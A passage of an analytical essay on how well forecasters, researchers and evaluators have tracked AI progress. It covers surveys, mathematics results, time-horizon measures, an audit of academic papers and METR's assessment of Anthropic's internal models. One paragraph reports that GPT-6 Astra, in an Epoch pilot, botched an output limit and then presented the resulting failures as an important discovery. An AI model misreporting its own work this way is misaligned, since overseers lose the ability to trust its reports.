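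The 2016 survey asked about 32 milestones, and the nearer ones allow a better test. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the results after six years. It compared the number of milestones that had happened with the number the experts had expected by then, and found the overall forecast "just right". But individual forecasts were wrong in both directions. AI began writing high-school essays in 2022, about four years before the experts' median forecast, while it still couldn't fold laundry or beat people at the video game Angry Birds, both of which they had expected by then. The comparison also doesn't test the forecasts for milestones that the experts had placed decades away, including the most difficult mathematics.

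### The mathematics forecasts

In the December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers estimated when AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

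LEAP's experts were more optimistic in August and September 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by the end of 2027, rising to 20 percent for 2030 and 60 percent for 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, but the experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50 percent and another quarter gave 10 percent or less.

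Many of the panelists with low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved one problem in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution is about 9 percent by the end of 2027, 19 percent by 2030 and 46 percent by 2040. The experts' median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are almost the same, so up to 2030 the median expert expected about as much from AI as from mathematicians working without it at their past rate. The match may be a coincidence, and a rate based on a single event is very uncertain.

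Others thought AI lacked the creativity needed, and that high scores on problems with known answers were poor evidence of creativity. Panelists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had solved ten major open problems by early August 2026. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that it had tried other major problems without success and had not yet solved any Millennium problem. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and was the one Hassabis had meant. The solution came about two months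 after the end of his forecast window, and from a different company.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, these resolved 90 of a list of the 500 most important open problems and included a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A proof of the full hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

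The researchers surveyed in December 2024 had expected to wait about 29 years for a result of this kind, but it took 21 months, or 6 percent of that time. Even the Hypermind forecasters' worst miss, on the MATH benchmark, was smaller by this measure. The hundreds of results that followed shouldn't count as separate misses, because a single model produced the October manuscripts, mostly from one prompt, after attempting about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are better evidence that the first solution wasn't a fluke than of how often forecasters are wrong.

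LEAP's question may still resolve as "no" for 2027. Its rules require a credible report of a solution from the Clay Institute, and the institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. Many panelists gave this as a reason for low forecasts, so the median partly reflects their view of the institute's procedures. Checking the solution may also take longer than usual. OpenAI released its proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

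### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. He judged company leaders slightly too optimistic, because what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

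Todd also graded his own predictions. In March 2025 he described where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026, and he judges about three of those predictions on track and three or four too slow. Of his later, formal forecasts, three were within his stated ranges and two were much too low. One of the low forecasts was a score of 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026. He puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53 percent, which would be eight problems out of 15. He had also given only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027.

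Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* forecast only $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year. Todd's own forecast, that the leading companies would reach $225 billion by the end of the year, may turn out too high.

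Todd chose the comparisons, and many of them concern mathematics and software, where AI has improved fastest. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. His verdict on company leaders depends on which of their statements he counts, because some of what they promised by specific dates did not happen.

His ranking of the groups is less well supported than his finding that most of their forecasts were too slow. In LEAP, superforecasters gave almost the same answers as experts on FrontierMath and the Millennium problems, and they expected the eight-hour time horizon two years sooner than the experts did. The public did expect less progress than the experts on most questions.

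Todd traces his early misses to two mistakes. He wasn't sure that the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new ones. He also assumed that steady progress would raise test scores in a straight line, which underestimates gains when scores are low. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved. For the 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026, he predicted six hours, almost exactly what the faster trend gives.

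## Where has AI progress been overestimated?

Since 2021, forecasters in surveys, panels and tournaments have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Prominent individuals, however, have often expected too much of AI, beginning in 1957 with Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research.

### Famous deadlines

| Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | 30 years late: IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
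| Simon, 1957: a computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | 1967 | At least 29 years late |
| Simon, 1965: "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a man can do | 1985 | Has still not happened |
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: "count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people can ride in driverless cars | 2017 | Three years late, and only in Phoenix |
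| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Disputed, but the number of radiologists has grown |
| Elon Musk, 2019: "very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | 2020 | Over four years late: Tesla's first service opened in 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Musk, 2024: "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | 2025 | Missed |
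| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025: "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year | 2025 | More than six months late at OpenAI itself |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: "in three to six months", AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed for code in general |

People remember these predictions partly because they failed, so the table can't show how often such predictions fail. Of the five settled predictions in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), only one came true, but the site deliberately picks the "loudest" predictions. Counting that one as a success is generous, because the site credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, when he had only put the chance above 16 percent.

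Simon's chess prediction took nearly 40 years to come true instead of ten. On the MATH benchmark, the Hypermind forecasters underestimated progress by about the same ratio. It is harder to say when Simon's prediction about a theorem came true. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but a person had supplied the conjecture. Someone with a stricter definition of "important" might say that the prediction came true only in 2026.

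Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and advised people to stop training radiologists. The AI Forecast Ledger marks him wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. That growth is a good reason to reject the advice, but it doesn't show whether the forecast was right. Hospitals could keep hiring radiologists even if software read scans better, because radiologists do other work too and cheaper readings may lead doctors to order more scans.

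Driving shows the same gap between a working system and its wide use. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened its driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Four years later, driverless cars provided only about 0.3 percent of American ride-hailing trips. The technology has also improved more slowly than AI has at software tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated that Tesla's system improved at about 0.6 doublings a year, a rate at which a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years.

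The company leaders' predictions are recent, and some already look late rather than wrong. Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, and in October 2025 he said his prediction had come true inside Anthropic. At OpenAI, agents still worked fewer hours than the research staff in June 2026. By mid-August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*, they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. Whether Musk's prediction was wrong depends on what "smarter" means. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls the newest Claude model "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. That is well short of being smarter than every human, and Mollick points out that using a computer is only part of most jobs.

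Companies sometimes meet their deadlines. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company says it succeeded. But OpenAI was judging its own work, and its figures from the same month showed that a human still had to step in on more than half of the tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

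### Naam's case against the graphs

The most detailed argument that current forecasts are too high relies on records of this kind. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's time horizons with how often AI agents succeed at actual work inside OpenAI and Google. He estimates that the agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate already includes an upward adjustment for failures that may not be the agents' fault, such as those caused by ambiguous instructions.

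Naam then estimated the horizons that METR's chart implies for the same models, using a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index double the 80 percent horizon. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times longer than the OpenAI horizon, and six hours for Google, 41 times longer than Google's. The original *AI 2027* curve, since revised, gave horizons more than 100 times too long. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

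One reason for the 33-fold gap is that METR times skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on one set of jobs. Naam acknowledges a difference of up to tenfold. If OpenAI's estimates of task length refer to its own researchers' time, dividing the gap by 5 to 18 reduces it to about two- to sevenfold.

The choice of an 80 percent success rate matters too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length. A logistic curve like METR's, fitted to the middle of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives these approximate horizons:

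| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80 percent horizons are less certain because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks used in this calculation. Still, the table suggests how Naam can be right about slow growth while OpenAI reports rapid progress. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming reliable on short ones. The 80 percent horizon matters more to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. But the 50 percent horizon doubled every five months, fairly close to the pace on METR's own tests.

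### Do delegated tasks measure what AI can do?

The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers give a better model harder tasks, its success rate may stay the same even though its ability has risen. They may also learn which tasks the agents handle well and delegate more of those, which raises the success rate without any improvement in the model. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the gain since March.

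The mix of tasks could have a large effect on the overall success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of those to write code for running models. The same agents would succeed on 52 percent of requests overall if researchers split them equally between the two tasks, but on 36 percent if four-fifths were for code.

An agent can also be useful well below an 80 percent success rate, because checking a failed attempt may take ten minutes while a successful one saves three hours. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices, so this shows heavy use more than willingness to pay.

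The Remote Labor Index is a fairer test of capability because it gives every model the same sample of real work, 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the AI succeeds if human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as the professional's. The best model completed 2.5 percent of the projects in October 2025. By 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 percent, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

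The index partly supports Naam on the level of capability. The projects took freelancers 29 hours and were worth about $580 on average, but the median price was $200, so a typical project took about ten hours if pay tracked time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 20.8 percent of the projects, while the October curve fitted above implies about 27 percent for ten-hour tasks inside OpenAI. The match may be luck, because freelance design and AI research are very different work, but it gives no sign that delegation makes OpenAI's agents look much worse than they are.

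The index's results contradict him on the rate of progress, though. The best result rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about 13 months, which is four doublings, and more than half of the gain came from a single new model. The index excludes physical work, conversations with clients and projects that last for months, so completing 41 percent of its projects doesn't mean AI can do 41 percent of remote work. But the rise shows that a sceptic's evidence can go out of date quickly. On 8 November 2026, a reader commenting on a post by Epoch AI still gave 2.5 percent as the best result, although the record had reached 15.8 percent in July.

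### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

That post described an attempt by Epoch AI's staff to automate their own jobs. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, with no human help.

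*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. That was still a failure, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

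*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forecast of that index would therefore have been little help in predicting which model would be more useful at Epoch.

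No model passed any task, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If the test drops each task once AI can do it, AI will always fail the tasks that remain. The average scores track progress better, though the last few requirements may be the hardest to meet.

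Results also depend on the standard. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which models in late 2025 produced work that was usable without edits on about 65 percent of tasks, but their chance of producing "superior" work never exceeded 50 percent. Consistency can be a problem even on simple errands. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on ShellBench, a test with emails, calendars and receipts, but succeeded in all three identical attempts on fewer than half of the tasks. The agents usually missed the need to pick up a child from school.

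### More code, few extra releases

Even when AI does a task well, the benefit may not reach the final product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes to code). They worked on 50 percent more projects but published only 30 percent more releases.

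Demirer and colleagues attribute this to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code. A simplified version of their model shows how such a bottleneck limits output. Suppose production needs AI-assisted work *X* and human effort *H* in equal measure:

*Y* = (½*X*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from their estimate of how poorly one input replaces the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). Both inputs start at 1. If AI multiplies *X* by 2.8, the measured increase in commits, while *H* stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Even if *X* becomes infinite, output rises by only 26 percent.

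Users have gained even less than one would expect from the release figures. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch didn't rise in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It also excludes software that companies build for themselves, where the benefits might be larger.

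Hong and colleagues expect the economic effects to grow as AI reaches human quality on more tasks, because people will then stop checking its work. In the bottleneck model, the gain is large if the newly automated task is review, but very small if it is another task that was already fast. Forecasters who predict economic output by extending a trend in coding speed miss this difference.

AI's measured effect on the whole economy is small so far. The commentator Richard Hanania thinks people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that official statistics understate annual US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out value created by companies, mainly Nvidia, that design chips but don't manufacture them. But that value comes from selling chips, so it doesn't show that AI has made its users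 more productive. Most forecasters didn't expect a large economic effect by now, so Hanania's complaint applies mainly to the boldest predictions.

### Overestimated at what?

Many disputes about AI progress mix three questions: whether AI can do a well-specified task, whether it is useful in ordinary, messy work, and how widely people have adopted it. People who cite a mathematical proof are addressing the first question. Naam and Epoch AI are mostly concerned with the second, and Hanania with the effects of adoption.

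A forecaster can underestimate what AI will be able to do and still overestimate its effect. Suppose he expected AI to handle eight-hour programming tasks in 2028, and expected companies to release twice as much software as soon as it could. He would have made both errors if AI reached that level in 2026 but releases rose by only 30 percent.

Forecasters have also overestimated some capabilities and underestimated some economic measures. Simon overestimated progress in chess, even though the game has fixed rules and a clear winner. The AI Digest respondents overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by seven points. Metaculus forecasters overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers, but forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been far too low. Customers evidently found enough use for unreliable models to pay much more for them than forecasters expected.

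## Do published assessments describe current AI?

Most people learn what AI can do from other people's tests. A doctor reads a clinical study, and a civil servant reads an official report or a company's risk assessment. By then the tested models may have better successors, and outsiders may have had no chance to test the strongest ones. The largest check on academic papers is *Frontier Lag*, an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor revised in September 2026.

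### An audit of 18,574 papers

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model", "ChatGPT" or "Gemini". The search returned 112,303 records, of which they kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named language model on a practical task and reported a numerical result. They had a language model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, sort the papers by title and abstract, and compared its labels with human labels on a sample of 231.

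They then measured how far each paper's models were from the frontier using the ECI, which puts models on a single scale with GPT-5 at 150. A paper's score is that of the best model it tested. The frontier is the best publicly available model on the date of the test. If the best model a paper tested scored 130 and the frontier model scored 142, the gap is 12 points.

The median gap to the frontier was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers that could be scored. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so this gap is roughly ten months of progress. About one paper in six tested the frontier model itself, and a quarter were more than 16.7 points behind.

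The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year, or about four months of progress. Researchers moved to better models, but the ones they tested improved only two-thirds as fast as the frontier. In the third quarter of 2025, the best model tested in a paper was still most often GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

Age explains only part of the gap. Companies often sell a cheaper, weaker version of a model alongside the best one, and researchers on a budget may test the cheaper one. Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers that could have tested a stronger model from the same family, released within 90 days of the one they used. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points, but this figure depends heavily on one release date. Most of these papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available, and the audit lists the two releases as exactly 90 days apart. Using OpenAI's release date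 for GPT-4, which differs by one day, lowers the median to 8.54.

The ECI gap does not account for the settings researchers used, such as whether the model could search the web or reason at length before answering. Among 1,044 abstracts about models with a reasoning mode, only 2.2 percent stated whether it was on. The share was higher in full texts, at 21.2 percent, but only about 1 percent of full texts gave every setting that applied. Reporting may be somewhat better in leading journals. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review of 159 medical papers from such journals, of which 97 percent named the model version but only 6 percent reported whether the model had web access.

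Abstracts often leave unclear even the information that the paper contains. An estimated 52.5 percent of abstracts drew a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general rather than the models tested. The classifier flagged only about 42 percent, but compared with the human labels, it missed about a quarter of the general claims and wrongly flagged about one in twenty of the others. If the true share is *p*, the classifier should flag 0.75*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), and setting that equal to 42 percent gives a *p* of about 53 percent. Using only one human coder's labels as the standard changes the estimate to 50.2 percent, and using only the other's changes it to 58.6 percent.

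Researchers who test a dozen of the best models have some justification for generalizing about language models, and the audit doesn't distinguish them from researchers who test one old chatbot. But the odds of a general claim rose by 23 percent a year, while the tested models fell further behind the frontier.

### When did the tests take place?

The headline gap depends heavily on assumed testing dates, because only 18.4 percent of the full texts stated when the researchers ran their tests. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and could be scored, the median gap was just 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress.

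One likely reason is that 180 days is too short. It approximates the time from submission to publication and leaves out the time spent analysing the results and writing the paper. If researchers ran their tests more than 180 days before publication, the audit may compare their models with a frontier that didn't exist yet. With an assumed delay of a year, the median gap falls to 3.83 points, close to the figure for papers with stated dates. But those papers may also be unusual. Medical papers were far more likely than coding papers to state a date (28 percent against 5 percent), and authors who report dates may be more careful about choosing models.

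The uncertainty matters less to a reader than it seems, because when the gap at testing is shorter, the wait before publication is longer. The table converts each median gap to months at a rate of 12.5 points a year and adds the assumed delay.

| Assumed delay from testing to publication | Median gap at testing | Gap in months | Total age at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 points | 14 | 14 months |
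| 180 days | 10.45 points | 10 | 16 months |
| 365 days | 3.83 points | 4 | 16 months |

This check is rough because the rows cover slightly different sets of papers and progress was not perfectly steady. It suggests that, whichever delay is right, the typical paper describes AI from well over a year before publication.

The guessed dates don't explain the growing gap either. In April 2023 the best model in a newly published paper was on average 7.64 points behind that month's frontier, and by April 2026 it was 22.46 points behind. Some of this growth may come from papers that mention only "ChatGPT" without a version. Gringras and Salahshoor count these as GPT-3.5, though by 2026 many probably used a newer model. But such papers were only about 4 percent of that year's total, which could add a point or two to the average gap.

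### Is old evidence wrong?

A finding can be true even if the study used an old model. The audit doesn't support the suspicion that studies with discouraging results used worse models. Papers with negative conclusions used models 0.29 points closer to the frontier than papers with positive ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Researchers may choose different tasks for different models, so this comparison can't show what would happen if they repeated a particular study with a newer model.

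Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* describes a study from Oxford University in which people often got wrong health advice from AI. The participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. By the time the results were in the news, OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2, so there is good reason not to quote the error rate as a fact about current chatbots. But the study traced most of the errors to how people asked their questions, and the age of the models doesn't show whether a stronger model would ask for the missing details or answer a badly put question just as badly.

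The Oxford result is therefore weak evidence about today's models, and it would be a guess to assume either that the problem remains or that it has gone away.

### Following one study from test to citation

In a hypothetical study, a team tests GPT-4o on legal questions in August 2025, when GPT-5 is already out. GPT-4o was the best model available when it came out in May 2024, and it scores 128.8 on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. The team spends three months analysing the answers and writing the paper, and review and publication take another six. Six months after that, a government adviser cites the abstract in a briefing on AI and legal aid. The table assumes that the frontier rises by 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150.

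| Stage | Date | Months since GPT-4o's release | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | August 2025 | 15 | 21 points |
| Submission | November 2025 | 18 | 25 points |
| Publication | May 2026 | 24 | 32 points |
| Citation | November 2026 | 30 | 39 points |

Half of the 30 months had passed before the team began. If they had tested GPT-5 instead, the briefing would still describe a model that was 15 months old. At one doubling every 129 days, METR's time horizon would grow more than elevenfold in those 15 months. Paying for the best model removes half the delay in this example, and faster publication would have to remove the rest.

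An adviser who reads only the abstract cannot easily notice the delay, which may grow as people keep citing the briefing for years.

GPT-4o is a realistic choice. It was the most common best model in papers published from October 2025 to March 2026.

Official reports face the same problem on a shorter cycle. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, first appeared in January 2025 and was meant to be annual, but by October its leaders had published an extra update. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had risen from about 5 to 25 percent since the start of the year, and the best score on FrontierMath from about 10 to 25 percent. The update was also soon out of date, because the best FrontierMath score at the end of December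 was 40.7 percent.

### How tests understate a model

Even a test of the newest model can understate what it can do, because results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, reasoning settings and computing budget researchers give the model. A model without a code editor may fail to fix a bug that it could fix with one. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, METR found in 2024 that on some tasks these choices made a much larger difference than switching model versions.

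Small losses can also add up. If nine settings each leave a model with 95 percent of its performance, and the losses are independent, the model keeps 63 percent overall (0.95⁹). If each leaves 90 percent, it keeps 39 percent. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that nine changes would lower Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 80.8 percent at its strongest settings to 9.9 percent. Their estimate is more a thought experiment than a measurement, because only three of the nine steps use direct comparisons on that test, and each of those also switches to an older model. In practice, the losses may not be independent, since a good prompt may make up for a missing tool.

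The people who build AI use it very differently from most academic testers. OpenAI reports that in October 2026, the top tenth of its researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 worth of AI a day at customer prices. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to iXBT. Testing a free chatbot by pasting in questions one at a time may give a fair picture of what an ordinary user gets, which is what a doctor worried about patients needs to know, but it is a poor guide to what AI can do when far more money is spent on running it.

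Tests with a ceiling also understate a model's ability, because they can't measure ability beyond their hardest tasks. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks in February 2026, the central estimate of its time horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee pointed out that nobody could tell whether this apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. A preview of Anthropic's next model, Mythos, then reached a time horizon of about 16 hours, the upper limit of what METR could measure, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

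Staff surveys are an alternative when models score near the maximum on tests, but they also have problems. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated AI research was low, based partly on a survey about model use. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey's sample was small and its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

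The risk report had also fallen behind the frontier. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the report's claims covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not the Mythos preview. Anyone who read only the report and the review would have learned about the second-best model, even though METR published a time horizon for the Mythos preview on 8 May, the same day it published a version of the review.

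### Models that outsiders cannot test

Companies finish training a model some time before they release it, if they release it at all. *Frontier Lag* leaves out unreleased models because it compares papers with the best public model. The gap between the typical paper and the best existing model is therefore larger than *Frontier Lag* reports, by an amount that outsiders usually can't measure.

AI companies sometimes give evaluators access to their internal models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and read the models' chains of thought, the notes a model writes while working on a problem. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence went into the public version, but they had no control over the rest of the text.

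From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR ran a longer study at Anthropic of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Mother Jones reports that four researchers spent 11 weeks on it. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing and efficiency, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

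This study led the *AI 2027* team to bring its dates forward. It estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace was also plausible. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's team did not fully agree on how to interpret the evidence.

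METR compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### What the hidden models changed

Anthropic had already estimated, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR calls these three models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express.

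The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty. The new points matter more for the shape of the trend. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and then carried on at its old pace. An invented example shows why later data can distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration. Suppose a company's models used to gain one point a month:

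| | Gain after 6 months | Gain after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of 6 points, then the old pace | 12 points | 18 points |
| Twice the old pace throughout | 12 points | 24 points |

After six months the two histories look identical, but they lead to very different forecasts. Only models from the following months can show which is right, and Anthropic's were available only inside the company. A forecaster working from public releases in October could have projected the slower trend without any error in reasoning.

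The two patterns can also occur together. In public data covering all companies, Epoch AI found that performance jumped once with the arrival of reasoning models, which then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These were the most dramatic numbers METR collected, but Infobae reports that METR considered them very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up one person's work is not the same as speeding up the company's.

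### Can anyone check METR's conclusion?

METR published a week after its study ended, so its account was much more current than a typical academic paper, but outsiders can check a paper's data and methods much more easily. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the removed evidence, and they did depend on it. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another group that saw all of it might have reached a different figure.

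Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who had argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, said the company had "made the right call", though it was still weighing the pros and cons. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he added that METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions and that he shared many of them. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. His agreement is some evidence for METR's conclusion, because he has seen the missing material, but he also helps run the company under study.

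Critics also question how independent METR can be when it needs the company's permission to enter. According to Mother Jones, one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires anyone in that position to step aside. It takes no money from AI companies, though they give it access to their models, and none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time. None of this suggests that the estimate is biased in a particular direction, but a company unhappy with an evaluator could refuse the next visit, which a bank can't do to its examiners.

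The estimate also has technical weaknesses. The index behind it measures tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to verify. Naam argues that automatically graded tests select for well-defined tasks and miss the messiness of real work. If Anthropic's models improved twice as fast on such tasks but hardly faster at choosing which experiment to run, the index would still show a doubling in the rate of improvement. METR accepted that its focus on verifiable tasks could exaggerate the acceleration, but it also saw signs that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

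The baseline may also be too low. METR thought Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. If the company's normal rate was 25 percent higher than the one METR used, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5.

The result may not apply to other companies. Two weeks after METR's report, OpenAI published more detailed data about its research, and Mother Jones describes only a small increase in the company's rate of progress on a similar measure. The two companies may simply differ. Outsiders can examine OpenAI's figures more closely than Anthropic's, but OpenAI chose which figures to publish, and no outside team spent 11 weeks checking them.

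## How can a systematic lag be told from chance and selection?

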